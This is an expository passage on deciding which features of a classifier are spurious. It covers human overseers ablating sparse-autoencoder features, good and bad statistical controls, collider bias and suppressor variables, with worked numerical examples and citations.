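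Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this criterion is both too weak and too strict. Take four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data pass. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing the pairs too would prevent this but leave nothing to learn. They add that many of these correlations are worth keeping as defaults. Readers assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless the text suggests otherwise, and a model without such assumptions would understand less.

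The criterion makes more sense as a first filter. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated if its presence changes the probability of a label. It then separately tests whether the classifier relies on that attribute.

The second criterion concerns what would happen if someone changed the feature and nothing else. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let Z stand for something that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. They call f, the predictor, counterfactually invariant when its output would be the same whatever value Z had taken:

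f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. One can also ask whether the replacement would change the right answer.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a toy language that neither criterion implies the other. Every sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Suppose, however, that reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that the four combinations have these probabilities:

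| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80 percent of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the sentiment and fails the first criterion. But the right answer is invariant to the food, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment.

In the opposite case, α is zero and four endings occur equally often. "Is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" are positive, while "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" are negative. Each verb and adjective appears equally often with both sentiments, so no single word predicts the label. But swapping "is" and "isn't" reverses the sentiment every time. If someone deleted "isn't" because it had no correlation with the label, the model's predictions would be no better than chance.

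Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not change the right answer. We can measure in the data whether a feature predicts the label, but we need a causal account of how sentences get their labels to know whether changing the feature would change the right answer. This is why Eisenstein argues that there is no meaningful definition of spuriousness without domain knowledge.

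### The overseer's argument

Overseers don't usually write their reasoning out. To get from "this feature is irrelevant" to "it is safe to delete", they need something like the following premises:

1. The feature represents what its label says.
2. That thing is not part of the task.
3. What is not part of the task is not needed to reach the answer.
4. Removing the feature removes only that thing.
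5. The remaining model relies on what the developer intended.

The conclusion is that removing the feature improves generalisation.

Premise 1 is most likely to hold when a feature responds to a single word, such as "she". It fails when a feature tracks something that happens to appear alongside the labelled thing in the passages the overseer read.

This failure can be hard to notice. Researchers often find the direction for a concept by training a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from activations without it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such directions often classify very accurately while relying heavily on things that are correlated with the concept but not necessary for it. SAE features are found differently, but an overseer who names one from the passages that activate it most can make the same mistake. A label may also stop fitting when the inputs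 change. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), classifiers built on SAE features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data than classifiers built on the raw activations, possibly because the autoencoders had learned shortcuts.

Premise 2 holds for the metal token on the X-ray, which nobody would consider part of diagnosing pneumonia. It fails if the overseer misunderstands the task, for example if they delete the features for anglers from a model that is supposed to describe whole photographs.

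The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to accept without noticing. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives a case where it holds: replacing Spielberg with any other director would not change the sentiment of "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". The paper contrasts this with the word "not", which researchers have often listed as a spurious feature because models rely on it too crudely. No one can tell whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts another sentence without knowing that "not" is there. The premise therefore fails when a feature that seems to be outside the task, or that cannot settle the answer alone, helps the model interpret or correct something else.

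A more general version of premise 3 is that only the causes of the outcome are worth keeping, because causal relationships are the ones that last. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about health, employment, education and politics. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They trained models on the causes alone and on all the features, then tested both on the original population and a different one. The models with all the features were more accurate on both populations in all 16 tasks. Adding the effects of the outcome to its causes also improved accuracy on the new population.

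In a reply, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps. Several of the supposed causes were among the features whose relationship with the outcome had changed most between populations, while many non-causal features had barely changed. They also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

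where x is a causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model that uses everything wins. If s becomes −1, so that the non-causal relationships reverse, the model that uses only x wins.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features do better only after a strong shift. An overseer who deletes a feature because it is non-causal is therefore assuming that its relationship with the answer will change a lot. SHIFT's overseers did not apply such a strict rule, because they would have wanted to keep "surgery" in a biography even though it is an effect of being a nurse. The results are still evidence against treating "non-causal" and "won't generalise" as the same thing.

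Premise 4 holds when the autoencoder represents the unwanted property with separate features. A benchmark adapted from SHIFT is designed to measure this separation, and *Aligned Training* (2026) interprets a high score as meaning that the unwanted attribute can be removed "without collateral damage to the target concept". The premise fails when a single feature represents both the unwanted property and the target concept, as with the grammar questions for which the CAFT paper found no separate features. SHIFT's optional retraining is meant to repair the resulting damage.

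Conversely, a property may be spread over several features, so deleting one leaves the rest of the property in place. This division can depend on the autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a feature in one autoencoder has the same effect as ablating its match in another that differs only in its random seed. Because the second autoencoder may split that feature into several, the test also allows replacements built from up to eight features.

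The biography classifier is again the best case for premise 5. After SHIFT, its answers matched gender only about half the time, while its accuracy on professions rose. The premise fails when the model starts relying on another unintended feature. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained models to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the model more sensitive to whether the person was wearing earrings.

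The first four premises have to hold for every feature that the overseer deletes. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds for 90 percent of features, independently of the others. All four then hold for about 66 percent of features, so if an overseer deletes 55 features, at least one premise will be false for about 19 of them. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, because other features can often do the same job. Deleting a needed feature can even be worthwhile if the model was misusing it badly enough. An edit may therefore be good even if a premise is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

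### Purposes and causes

The strongest defence of human judgment is that data cannot determine what a model is for. Balanced data can separate gender from profession, but a person still has to decide which one the classifier should use. Even a perfect causal diagram of nursing would not settle whether a classifier may use gender.

Marks and colleagues therefore have good reason to define the problem by what the developer intended and to have a person recognise it. Bell and Wang reach a similar view from their survey. Infinitely many functions fit any training set, so calling some correlations wrong reflects what the developer wanted. A statistical test used in place of the overseer would still depend on that choice, but less visibly.

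This defence covers premise 2. The overseer, or whoever the overseer acts for, has the authority to decide that gender should not count. Others may object that this purpose is bad, but they cannot refute it by measuring the model. The remaining premises are claims about the model and the world, and an overseer with a clear purpose can still be mistaken about them.

Veitch and colleagues make the same division. They write that whether a dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement" for each analyst, but the right way to remove it depends on the true causal structure. Suppose an analyst wants to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get without the review's sentiment affecting the prediction. The text affects the votes because people read it before voting. If sentiment and votes are related only because books attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters,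 an invariant predictor must have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews.

Another analyst predicts a film's star rating from a review and doesn't want genre to matter. Because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, an invariant predictor must have the same distribution of predictions in every genre among films with the same rating, though the overall distribution may differ between genres. In general, a predictor cannot satisfy both this requirement and the first analyst's. Enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. Both analysts have the same kind of purpose, and they cannot determine from it which requirement applies.

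In everyday language, "gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse" can mean that a classifier ought not to use gender, which a developer is entitled to decide. It can also mean that gender carries no information about who is a nurse, which is false in most real collections of biographies. An overseer may start with the first meaning and then delete a feature because they assume the second is true.

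The decision that gender should not count is also a decision about the classifier's answers. It can be expressed as counterfactual invariance, which means that a man and a woman with the same career should get the same label. A classifier could meet that requirement while a pronoun feature is still active inside it, so deleting the feature is only one way to try to make the answers invariant.

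## Good and bad controls, and what they say about deleting features

Statisticians have long argued over a problem much like the overseer's. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether smoking causes lung cancer can't order people to smoke, so they compare smokers with non-smokers and hold other variables fixed, such as age, for a fairer comparison. These variables are called controls. Some controls make the estimate worse, though many researchers learn that adding more is always better, or at least harmless. An analyst can't tell which controls are bad without a causal diagram. The overseer similarly skips the diagram by assuming, in the third premise, that whatever is outside the task is not needed for the answer.

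### The back-door criterion

The effect of a suspected cause X on an outcome Y is the average change in Y when someone raises X by one unit and lets everything else follow its normal course. X and Y can also be correlated for other reasons, and the analyst wants to remove that part of the correlation while keeping the part due to the effect.

A path is any route from X to Y along the arrows of the diagram, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path starts with an arrow into X, as in smoking ← age → cancer. A mediator or common cause on a path lets correlation through until the analyst controls for it. A collider stops correlation until the analyst controls for it, or for something it affects. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give the back-door criterion in these terms. A set of controls Z is enough to estimate the effect if

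1. nothing in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The analyst can then compare cases that have the same Z but different X, and average the result over the values of Z in the population:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, Z] ]

The diagram justifies equating the left side, which describes an intervention that nobody carried out, with the right side, which can be computed from observed data alone.

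When the relationships are linear, and every variable has mean zero and standard deviation one, a single formula is enough to check a control. Without Z, the regression coefficient of X is just the correlation r_XY. With Z in the regression it becomes

β = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_ZY) / (1 − r_XZ²)

### Five kinds of control

Cinelli and colleagues work through eighteen diagrams. The table applies the formula to five of them, with every arrow set to a strength of 0.5. U and W are unmeasured variables.

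| Role of Z | Diagram | True effect of X | Estimate without Z | Estimate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← Z → Y, and X → Y | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pre-treatment collider | X ← U → Z ← W → Y, and X → Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Bias amplifier | Z → X ← U → Y, and X → Y | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of the outcome | X → Y → Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

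Only the confounder is a good control. The mediator is the simplest bad control. The whole effect runs through it, so controlling for it hides the effect.

The pre-treatment collider is also called an M-structure, because the diagram looks like an M when U and W are drawn at the top. Z affects neither X nor Y, but it shares one cause with X and another with Y. Controlling for Z makes those two causes correlate, which opens a path between X and Y.

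The bias amplifier is less intuitive. The estimate is already too high because the unmeasured U affects both X and Y. Z is related to Y only through its effect on X, so the variation in X that comes from Z is not confounded by U. Controlling for Z removes that variation, and U then accounts for a larger share of what remains, which increases the bias.

Cinelli and colleagues illustrate controlling for an effect of the outcome with a puzzle from economic history. In nineteenth-century Britain and America, men in the surviving records got shorter while nutrition improved. Many of the records are of soldiers, and taller men may have had better prospects in civilian life, so height affected who enlisted. A historian who studies only soldiers therefore controls for enlistment, an effect of height, even without putting it in a regression. The one exception is when X has no effect on Y. Controlling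 for an effect of Y then does no harm, and the formula correctly gives zero.

A popular rule is to control for anything that comes before X and correlates with both X and Y. Confounders pass this test, but so do the collider and the amplifier in the table. The rule also excludes some harmless controls that come after X. Knowing the timing rules out some diagrams, but it isn't enough to distinguish a confounder from a collider that also comes before X.

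### How much does M-bias matter?

The statistician Donald Rubin thought that exact M-structures were too rare to worry about. In an example about smoking and lung cancer, he had included seat-belt use among the earlier variables to control for. Pearl objected that seat-belt use reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which also affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which also affects cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, this is an M-structure and seat-belt use is a bad control.

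Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the size of the error. Let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the four arrows of the M, in order from X to Y. If X has no effect on Y, controlling for the collider gives an estimate of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

where the right answer is zero. A product of four moderate numbers is tiny. If all four are 0.2, the error is 0.0016, and if they are 0.3 it is 0.0082. Now suppose that seat-belt use, or whatever it stands for, also affects smoking and cancer directly, again with strengths of 0.2. Leaving it out gives an error of 0.056, and including it gives an error of 0.0017. Ding and Miratrix also doubt that the two attitudes are independent, since income and family background probably affect both. They conclude that controlling for everything measured beforehand is reasonable except in extreme cases.

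Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the algebra but rejected the conclusion. Pearl judged the new error by its size relative to the error the analyst was trying to remove. By Pearl's formula, the new error is about 20 to 30 percent as large when the correlations are between 0.2 and 0.3, and about 70 to 90 percent as large when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. (Pearl printed higher figures than the formula gives, 20.8 to 32.9 percent for the first range and 93.7 to 137 percent for the second.) Pearl also pointed out that the two errors can reinforce each other when some correlations are negative.

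In their *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix conceded that the error can be large if the system is close to deterministic or the signs are unfavourable, but said that both conditions are unusual in the social sciences.

Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried millions of combinations of strengths and signs. With an M-structure whose two hidden causes are correlated, controlling for the collider made little difference in 81 percent of combinations, helped in 6 percent and hurt in 13 percent. If the collider was also a confounder, and the hidden causes were independent, controlling helped in 62.5 percent and hurt in only 5 percent. These are shares of a grid, so they don't measure how often real studies go wrong. Thoemmes's objection to controlling for everything is that an analyst would never know whether their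 own data were among the bad cases. (Thoemmes also recalls spending many hours with colleagues on a diagram for chronic pain and depression, after which they controlled for everything anyway.)

More recent work still finds that the answer depends on the case. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) puts typical M-bias below 5 percent, rising to between 10 and 25 percent when causes interact or are very common. It adds that a collider that X and Y affect directly can cause as much bias as a confounder.

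On this evidence, Ding and Miratrix seem right about a typical survey with weak and noisy relationships. But their reassurance doesn't apply to data selected by a strict rule, and the ambiguous set of biographies was selected by a rule that is about as strict as possible.

### A collider by hand

Suppose 400 students apply for a scholarship. Half have high marks and half are good at sport, and the two are unrelated, so there are 100 students with each combination. The college gives a scholarship to everyone with at least one strength, which excludes only the 100 students with neither.

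Of the 300 who remain, all 100 students without high marks are good at sport, compared with half of the 200 with high marks. Marks and sport therefore have a strong negative relationship among scholarship holders, even though they are unrelated among all the applicants.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, give an exact formula for cases like this. Let q be the share of people with the second trait, and let k₁₀ be the chance of keeping someone who has the first trait but not the second, with k₀₀, k₀₁ and k₁₁ defined in the same way. Among the people kept, the second trait is more common in those who have the first trait, compared with those who lack it, by

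d = q(1 − q)(k₀₀k₁₁ − k₁₀k₀₁) / [(q·k₁₁ + (1 − q)k₁₀)(q·k₀₁ + (1 − q)k₀₀)]

In the scholarship example, q is 0.5, k₀₀ is 0 and the other three k values are 1. The formula gives 0.25 × (−1) / (1 × 0.5) = −0.5, which matches the count.

The sign of d depends only on k₀₀k₁₁ − k₁₀k₀₁. If the college instead gave scholarships to 10 percent of students with neither strength, 30 percent of those with one and 90 percent of those with both, the two products would be equal and there would be no correlation. So selecting on a common effect doesn't always create a correlation, and when it does, the correlation can be positive.

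Colliders can do the same in a regression. Adlakha and Kuo (2023), in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (physics education research), simulated ten million cases in which X raises Y by 0.20 and both of them raise Z:

Z = 0.35X + 0.65Y + noise

A regression of Y on X alone gives the correct coefficient, 0.20. Adding Z changes it to −0.19, so an analyst who added Z to be careful would report that X lowers Y. The correlations are 0.20 between X and Y, 0.48 between X and Z, and 0.72 between Z and Y, so the formula for β gives (0.20 − 0.48 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.48²) = −0.19.

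### The birth-weight paradox

A reversal like this once made maternal smoking seem good for some babies. In the United States in 1991, infants of mothers who smoked were more likely to have a low birth weight and more likely to die. But among infants with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked died at 0.79 times the rate of those of nonsmokers.

Birth weight is a collider here. Smoking lowers it, and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which are much more dangerous to the infant. If an underweight infant's mother smoked, smoking is a likely explanation for the low weight. If she didn't, the low weight must have another cause, and *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's point that this cause may be far worse. Looking only at underweight infants therefore means comparing smokers' babies with an unusually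 sick group.

This account shows how the reversal could arise without any benefit from smoking, but it doesn't rule out other causes. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, death rates cross over in the same way between twins and single births, and between mothers with and without high blood pressure. Researchers have proposed other explanations for these crossovers as a group.

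### Does the analogy hold?

An overseer might conclude from the birth-weight paradox that extra variables are dangerous and that deleting features is the cautious choice. The confounder example would suggest the opposite. Which conclusion applies, if either, depends on how ablation differs from controlling.

Controlling for a variable adds it to a calculation, whereas ablation removes a feature from a model that already uses it. An overseer who deletes a needed feature is therefore like an analyst who omits a good control. Keeping a feature that is useful only because of a collider is like including a bad control. The distinction between good and bad controls therefore gives no general reason to prefer deleting features or keeping them.

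Deleting a feature from a model is exactly like dropping a variable from a regression only if someone retrains the model. When an analyst drops a variable, the software refits the other coefficients. Ablation alone leaves them unchanged, so it can leave behind weights that made sense only with the deleted feature present. In Adlakha and Kuo's simulated data, the best linear prediction of Y from both variables is −0.19X + 0.81Z. Suppose an overseer correctly recognises Z as a collider and sets it to its average, which is zero. The remaining prediction, −0.19X, has the wrong sign. Its mean squared error is 1.11, which is worse than the 1.00 from ignoring X and always predicting the average. Refitting the model gives 0.20X and an error of 0.96.

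With a confounder, it is the retraining that causes the distortion. If a model predicts Z as 0.35X + 0.65Y and an overseer ablates X, the weight on Y stays at 0.65, which is its true effect. After retraining, the weight is 0.72, because Y now also stands in for the missing X. (A later section follows this kind of substitution through real models.)

Another difference is that this kind of regression estimates an effect, whereas a classifier predicts an outcome, and a bad control can be an excellent predictor. In the simulated data, X alone explains 4 percent of the variation in Y, while X and the collider Z together explain about 55 percent. Someone who only needs to predict Y should therefore use Z, as long as its relationship to X and Y stays the same. If Z turned into pure noise with the same spread, the error of the two-variable prediction would rise from 0.45 to 1.77, far above the 0.96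 from X alone.

Taking the taxonomy literally would do the most damage with effects of the outcome, because an overseer who treated them all as bad controls would delete most of the legitimate evidence in the biographies, such as the word "surgery".

The last difference is between conditioning and intervening. Nguyen and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which some party guests eat tainted sandwiches, others already have the flu, and either causes a fever. Among the guests with a fever, those who avoided the sandwiches are more likely to have the flu. Suppose instead that a doctor gives every guest a drug that brings their temperature to normal. Everyone then has the same temperature, but flu and sandwiches are as unrelated as before, because nobody has selected guests by temperature. Ablation is like the drug because it sets a feature to a constant on every input, and the earlier features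 that fed into it keep whatever relationship they had. Ablating a collider inside the model therefore doesn't produce collider bias.

| Lesson about controls | Does it apply to ablation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations alone can't identify a good control | Yes | Needed and spurious features can correlate equally well with the label |
| Omitting a confounder distorts the other coefficients | Only after retraining | Without retraining, the other weights don't change |
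| Controlling for a mediator hides the effect | Largely | If evidence reaches the answer only through one feature, ablating that feature blocks the evidence |
| Controlling for a collider makes its causes correlate | No | Ablation sets a value and doesn't select cases |
| An effect of the outcome is a bad control | No | Effects are often the best evidence for a prediction |
| Some controls amplify existing bias | No clear equivalent | The problem concerns variation in a treatment, and a classifier has none |

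One kind of feature that also has a parallel in regression is missing from the table. It is a variable that is unrelated to the answer but still improves the prediction by correcting another variable. The next section covers this kind.

### The training data as a collider

Collider bias can still get into the model through its training data, because someone decides which examples to include. For example, gender and profession both affect whether a person is included in the ambiguous set, and the formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives the size of the resulting correlation. Suppose the first trait is "is a woman" and the second is "is a nurse". Marks and colleagues kept female nurses and male professors, so k₁₁ and k₀₀ are 1, and they kept nobody else, so k₁₀ and k₀₁ are 0. The difference d is then 1, the largest it can be, whatever the share of nurses.

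The balanced set is also a selection, but it removes a correlation found in most real collections of biographies. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between two traits by k₀₀k₁₁ / (k₁₀k₀₁), so the right rates can cancel a correlation as easily as create one. If the odds of being a nurse rather than a professor were 20 times higher for women than for men, keeping only one in twenty of the female nurses' biographies and all the others would make gender and profession independent.

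Ablation is also possible on the ambiguous set, where controlling for gender is not. All the women are nurses and all the men are professors, so holding gender fixed leaves no difference in profession to compare. In the formula for β, the correlation between gender and profession is 1 and the denominator is zero. An overseer can still switch off a pronoun feature, because that experiment takes place in the computation graph and doesn't require examples of male nurses, but the data can't confirm that switching it off was the right choice.

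Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that selection of this kind is a common reason for neural networks to fail outside their training data. They give the example of people who photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa. Dogs and cats both spend time indoors and outdoors, but in the photographs the background predicts the animal. (They call the background a "confounding" signal, although in their own diagram the correlation comes from selection and not from a common cause.)

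One demonstration used training images with a single marked pixel, whose position depended on the correct class. The learning signal from the rest of the image was stronger at first, but after about 230 steps the marked pixels dominated, and the network ended up no better than chance on images without the marks. Every image contained other information about the correct class, but the marks gave the network an easier way to get the training labels right.

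Their remedy requires no overseer. They train a simple classifier, which they assume will learn the easy signal, on a compressed version of each image. They then alter the compressed images until the classifier's predictions are uncertain, and train a new network on the result. This worked even when the unwanted signal was present in every training example. On images of digits with coloured backgrounds, they report a gain of 76 percent over earlier methods.

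The assumption that the easy signal is the wrong one plays the same part here as the overseer's judgment does in SHIFT, and it is also a causal guess. It would probably have suited the biographies, where the original Pythia classifier followed gender far more than profession. It would fail on a task where the intended signal was the easier one to learn, and training data in which both signals always agree with the label would give no warning. (Selection can also affect the passages from which an overseer judges a feature, as a later section describes.)

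### No answer without a target and a setting

Social scientists still disagree about how to choose controls. Some run a regression with every plausible combination of controls and report all the estimates, so that readers can see how fragile a finding is. In *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, Okubo (2026) objects that this mixes estimates of different effects. Okubo argues that researchers must settle which effect they want to estimate and what the causal structure is before they can ask which controls to use.

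One of Okubo's examples is the extra pay that union members receive. Should an analyst control for occupation? If people's occupations affect whether they join a union, occupation is a confounder and belongs in the regression. If joining a union changes which jobs people get, occupation is a mediator, and controlling for it hides part of the effect. Across all the combinations of controls, one estimate in five was negative, which makes the finding look fragile. But Okubo drew up six candidate diagrams under which a suitable set of controls exists, and the estimate was positive and statistically significant under each of them. (A seventh diagram allowed no valid estimate from the available controls.)

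Whether a variable is a good control can depend on which effect you want to estimate, even when everyone agrees on the causal diagram. Cinelli and colleagues note that a mediator is a bad control for estimating the total effect of X, but can be the right one for estimating only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through it.

Whether to delete a feature from a predictive model also depends on how the model is used. Suppose a hospital trains a model on underweight newborns to predict which are most at risk, and an overseer finds a feature for whether the mother smoked. Among these newborns, smoking is a mildly favourable sign, so deleting the feature could make the predictions worse. If the hospital then used the model on all newborns, the same feature would push the predictions in the wrong direction. And if a doctor read the model's weights as advice for pregnant women, the feature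 would be dangerous whichever newborns the model was used on. An overseer who sees only the feature and the passages or records that activate it can't tell which of these situations applies.

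## Features unrelated to the answer that correct other features

Knowing a patient's age can improve a diagnosis even if the disease is equally common at every age. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary at 70 may be a sign of illness at 25, and a model that includes age can adjust for this. Age is then a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the answer but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. An overseer who removed age from the model because it is unrelated to the disease would make the diagnoses worse.

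### What makes a variable a suppressor

Let Y be the answer, X₁ an informative feature and X₂ the possible suppressor. X₂ is a suppressor if

1. P(Y | X₂) = P(Y), so X₂ says nothing about the answer by itself, and
2. P(Y | X₁, X₂) ≠ P(Y | X₁), so X₂ says something about the answer to anyone who already knows X₁.

The simplest diagram that produces this is

disease → blood pressure ← age

Blood pressure is a collider, so disease and age become correlated among people with the same reading, and a model can use that correlation to predict. (Definitions of suppressors vary. Some include variables that also predict the answer by themselves.)

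Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with numbers. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, 60 on average, and Y is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. One breakfast neither causes nor prevents diabetes, so C is unrelated to Y. But suppose the reading is 130. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is about 99 percent if the patient ate little (C = 20), 21 percent after an average breakfast, and less than 0.1 percent after a large one (C = 100), because the breakfast then accounts for the high reading. A model trained on such data will count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. Someone who looked only at the model might conclude that a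 big breakfast is protective.

### An exact example

In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative feature equals the answer minus the suppressor:

X₁ = Y − X₂

X₂ is independent of Y, but X₁ + X₂ = Y, so the best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1 and is always right.

Suppose Y is either 1 or −1, and X₂ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. If an overseer sets X₂ to zero, the model's output becomes Y − X₂, which has the right sign only 84 percent of the time. Retraining doesn't help, because only X₁ is left and any positive weight on it gives the same sign.

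It is hard to say whether the original model "uses" X₂. Haufe and colleagues point out that changing X₂ in the world would not affect the output, because X₁ would move by the same amount in the opposite direction. Ablation sets X₂ inside the model and leaves X₁ unchanged, so the output does change. An overseer who reasons correctly about the data graph will expect no change, and so will mispredict the effect of ablation.

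### A noisy example, and what happens if the noise changes

In the second example, the correction is imperfect:

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

Y is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. H₁ and H₂ are noise, with variances s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5 and a correlation of c = 0.8. X₂ contains nothing but noise, but it is noise that resembles the noise in X₁. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best possible classifier, which goes by the sign of

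X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)X₂ = X₁ − 1.01X₂

So the pure noise gets a slightly larger weight than the only informative feature.

The accuracy is Φ(1/√V), where V is the variance of the noise left in the score and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With both features, V = s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, and the accuracy is about 97 percent. Without X₂, V rises to 0.8 and the accuracy falls to about 87 percent, which roughly quadruples the error rate.

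Now suppose the model is used somewhere with a different noise correlation, c′. The unedited model still subtracts 1.01X₂, so

V = s₁²(1 + c² − 2cc′)

If the correlation flips to −0.8, V is 0.8 × (1 + 0.64 + 1.28) = 2.336 and accuracy falls to about 74 percent, because the model now adds noise instead of removing it. The edited model ignores X₂, so its accuracy stays at 87 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent under this change and two milder ones, and includes a model refitted to the new setting.

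| Noise correlation in use | X₂ kept | X₂ deleted | Refitted with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 97 | 87 | 97 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| 0 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| −0.8 | 74 | 87 | 97 |

Deletion becomes the better choice once c′ falls below c/2, here 0.4, even if the correlation hasn't disappeared or reversed. If c′ could only be 0.8 or −0.8, an overseer trying to maximize expected accuracy should delete X₂ only if a reversal seemed at least 45 percent likely.

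Whether X₂ is a needed feature therefore depends on how two sources of noise relate to each other in the setting where the model will be used. That relationship doesn't involve the answer. In the medical example, the model can still correct for age if it is moved to a hospital with older patients. But if most of the older patients there take drugs that lower their blood pressure, the model will subtract an age-related rise that is no longer present.

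Deletion can also undermine an overseer's attempt to make a model fair. Suppose X₂ is a person's sex, and the model uses it to subtract a difference between men's and women's baseline readings. An overseer deletes X₂ to stop predictions from varying with sex. In the noisy example, the covariance between X₂ and the unedited score is 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0, so the two were already uncorrelated. After deletion the score is just X₁, which has a correlation of 0.53 with X₂, so predictions now vary with sex.

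### Why a suppressor looks like a spurious feature

Overseers usually find out what a model relies on from an attribution method, which scores each feature's importance. They may naturally assume that an important feature is related to the answer. This holds if the method has what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, meaning that every feature with a non-zero score (beyond chance) is statistically associated with the answer.

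Most popular methods don't have this property. The table shows what the analysis by Wilming and colleagues implies for X₂ in the noisy example.

| Method | What it measures | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to the feature | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | That slope, averaged between a baseline and the input | Not zero |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Relevance passed back through the network | Not zero |
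| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted near one input | Not zero |
| SHAP, in both its marginal and conditional versions | Average change in the output as features become known | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that flips the answer | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output when someone sets the feature to a value | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
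| Pixel flipping | Loss of accuracy after removing the feature | Not zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | Zero |
| FIRM, M-plot | Average output among inputs that have a given value | Zero |

The methods in the last two rows use the correlations in the data. Among the other methods, only conditional SHAP does, and it still credits the suppressor. SHIFT's ranking also credits suppressors, because it estimates the effect of ablation from averaged slopes. A suppressor would therefore tend to appear on the list of features that an overseer inspects.

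To an overseer, a feature that is unrelated to the answer but corrects another feature looks the same as a spurious one. Both have a large effect on the output, and the passages that activate them have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a classifier identifies nurses by counting hospital words. Long biographies contain more words of every kind, so the classifier might use a feature for length to correct the count, even if nurses' and professors' biographies are equally long on average. The passages that activate the length feature would be long texts on all sorts of subjects, and most overseers would delete the feature.

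An ablation test wouldn't correct the mistake, because removing either a suppressor or a shortcut lowers accuracy on the training data. Researchers often take such a drop as proof that an attribution is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what the model relies on. Haufe and colleagues object that this rewards methods for picking out suppressors. The drop shows that the model relies on the feature, but it doesn't show why the model does so.

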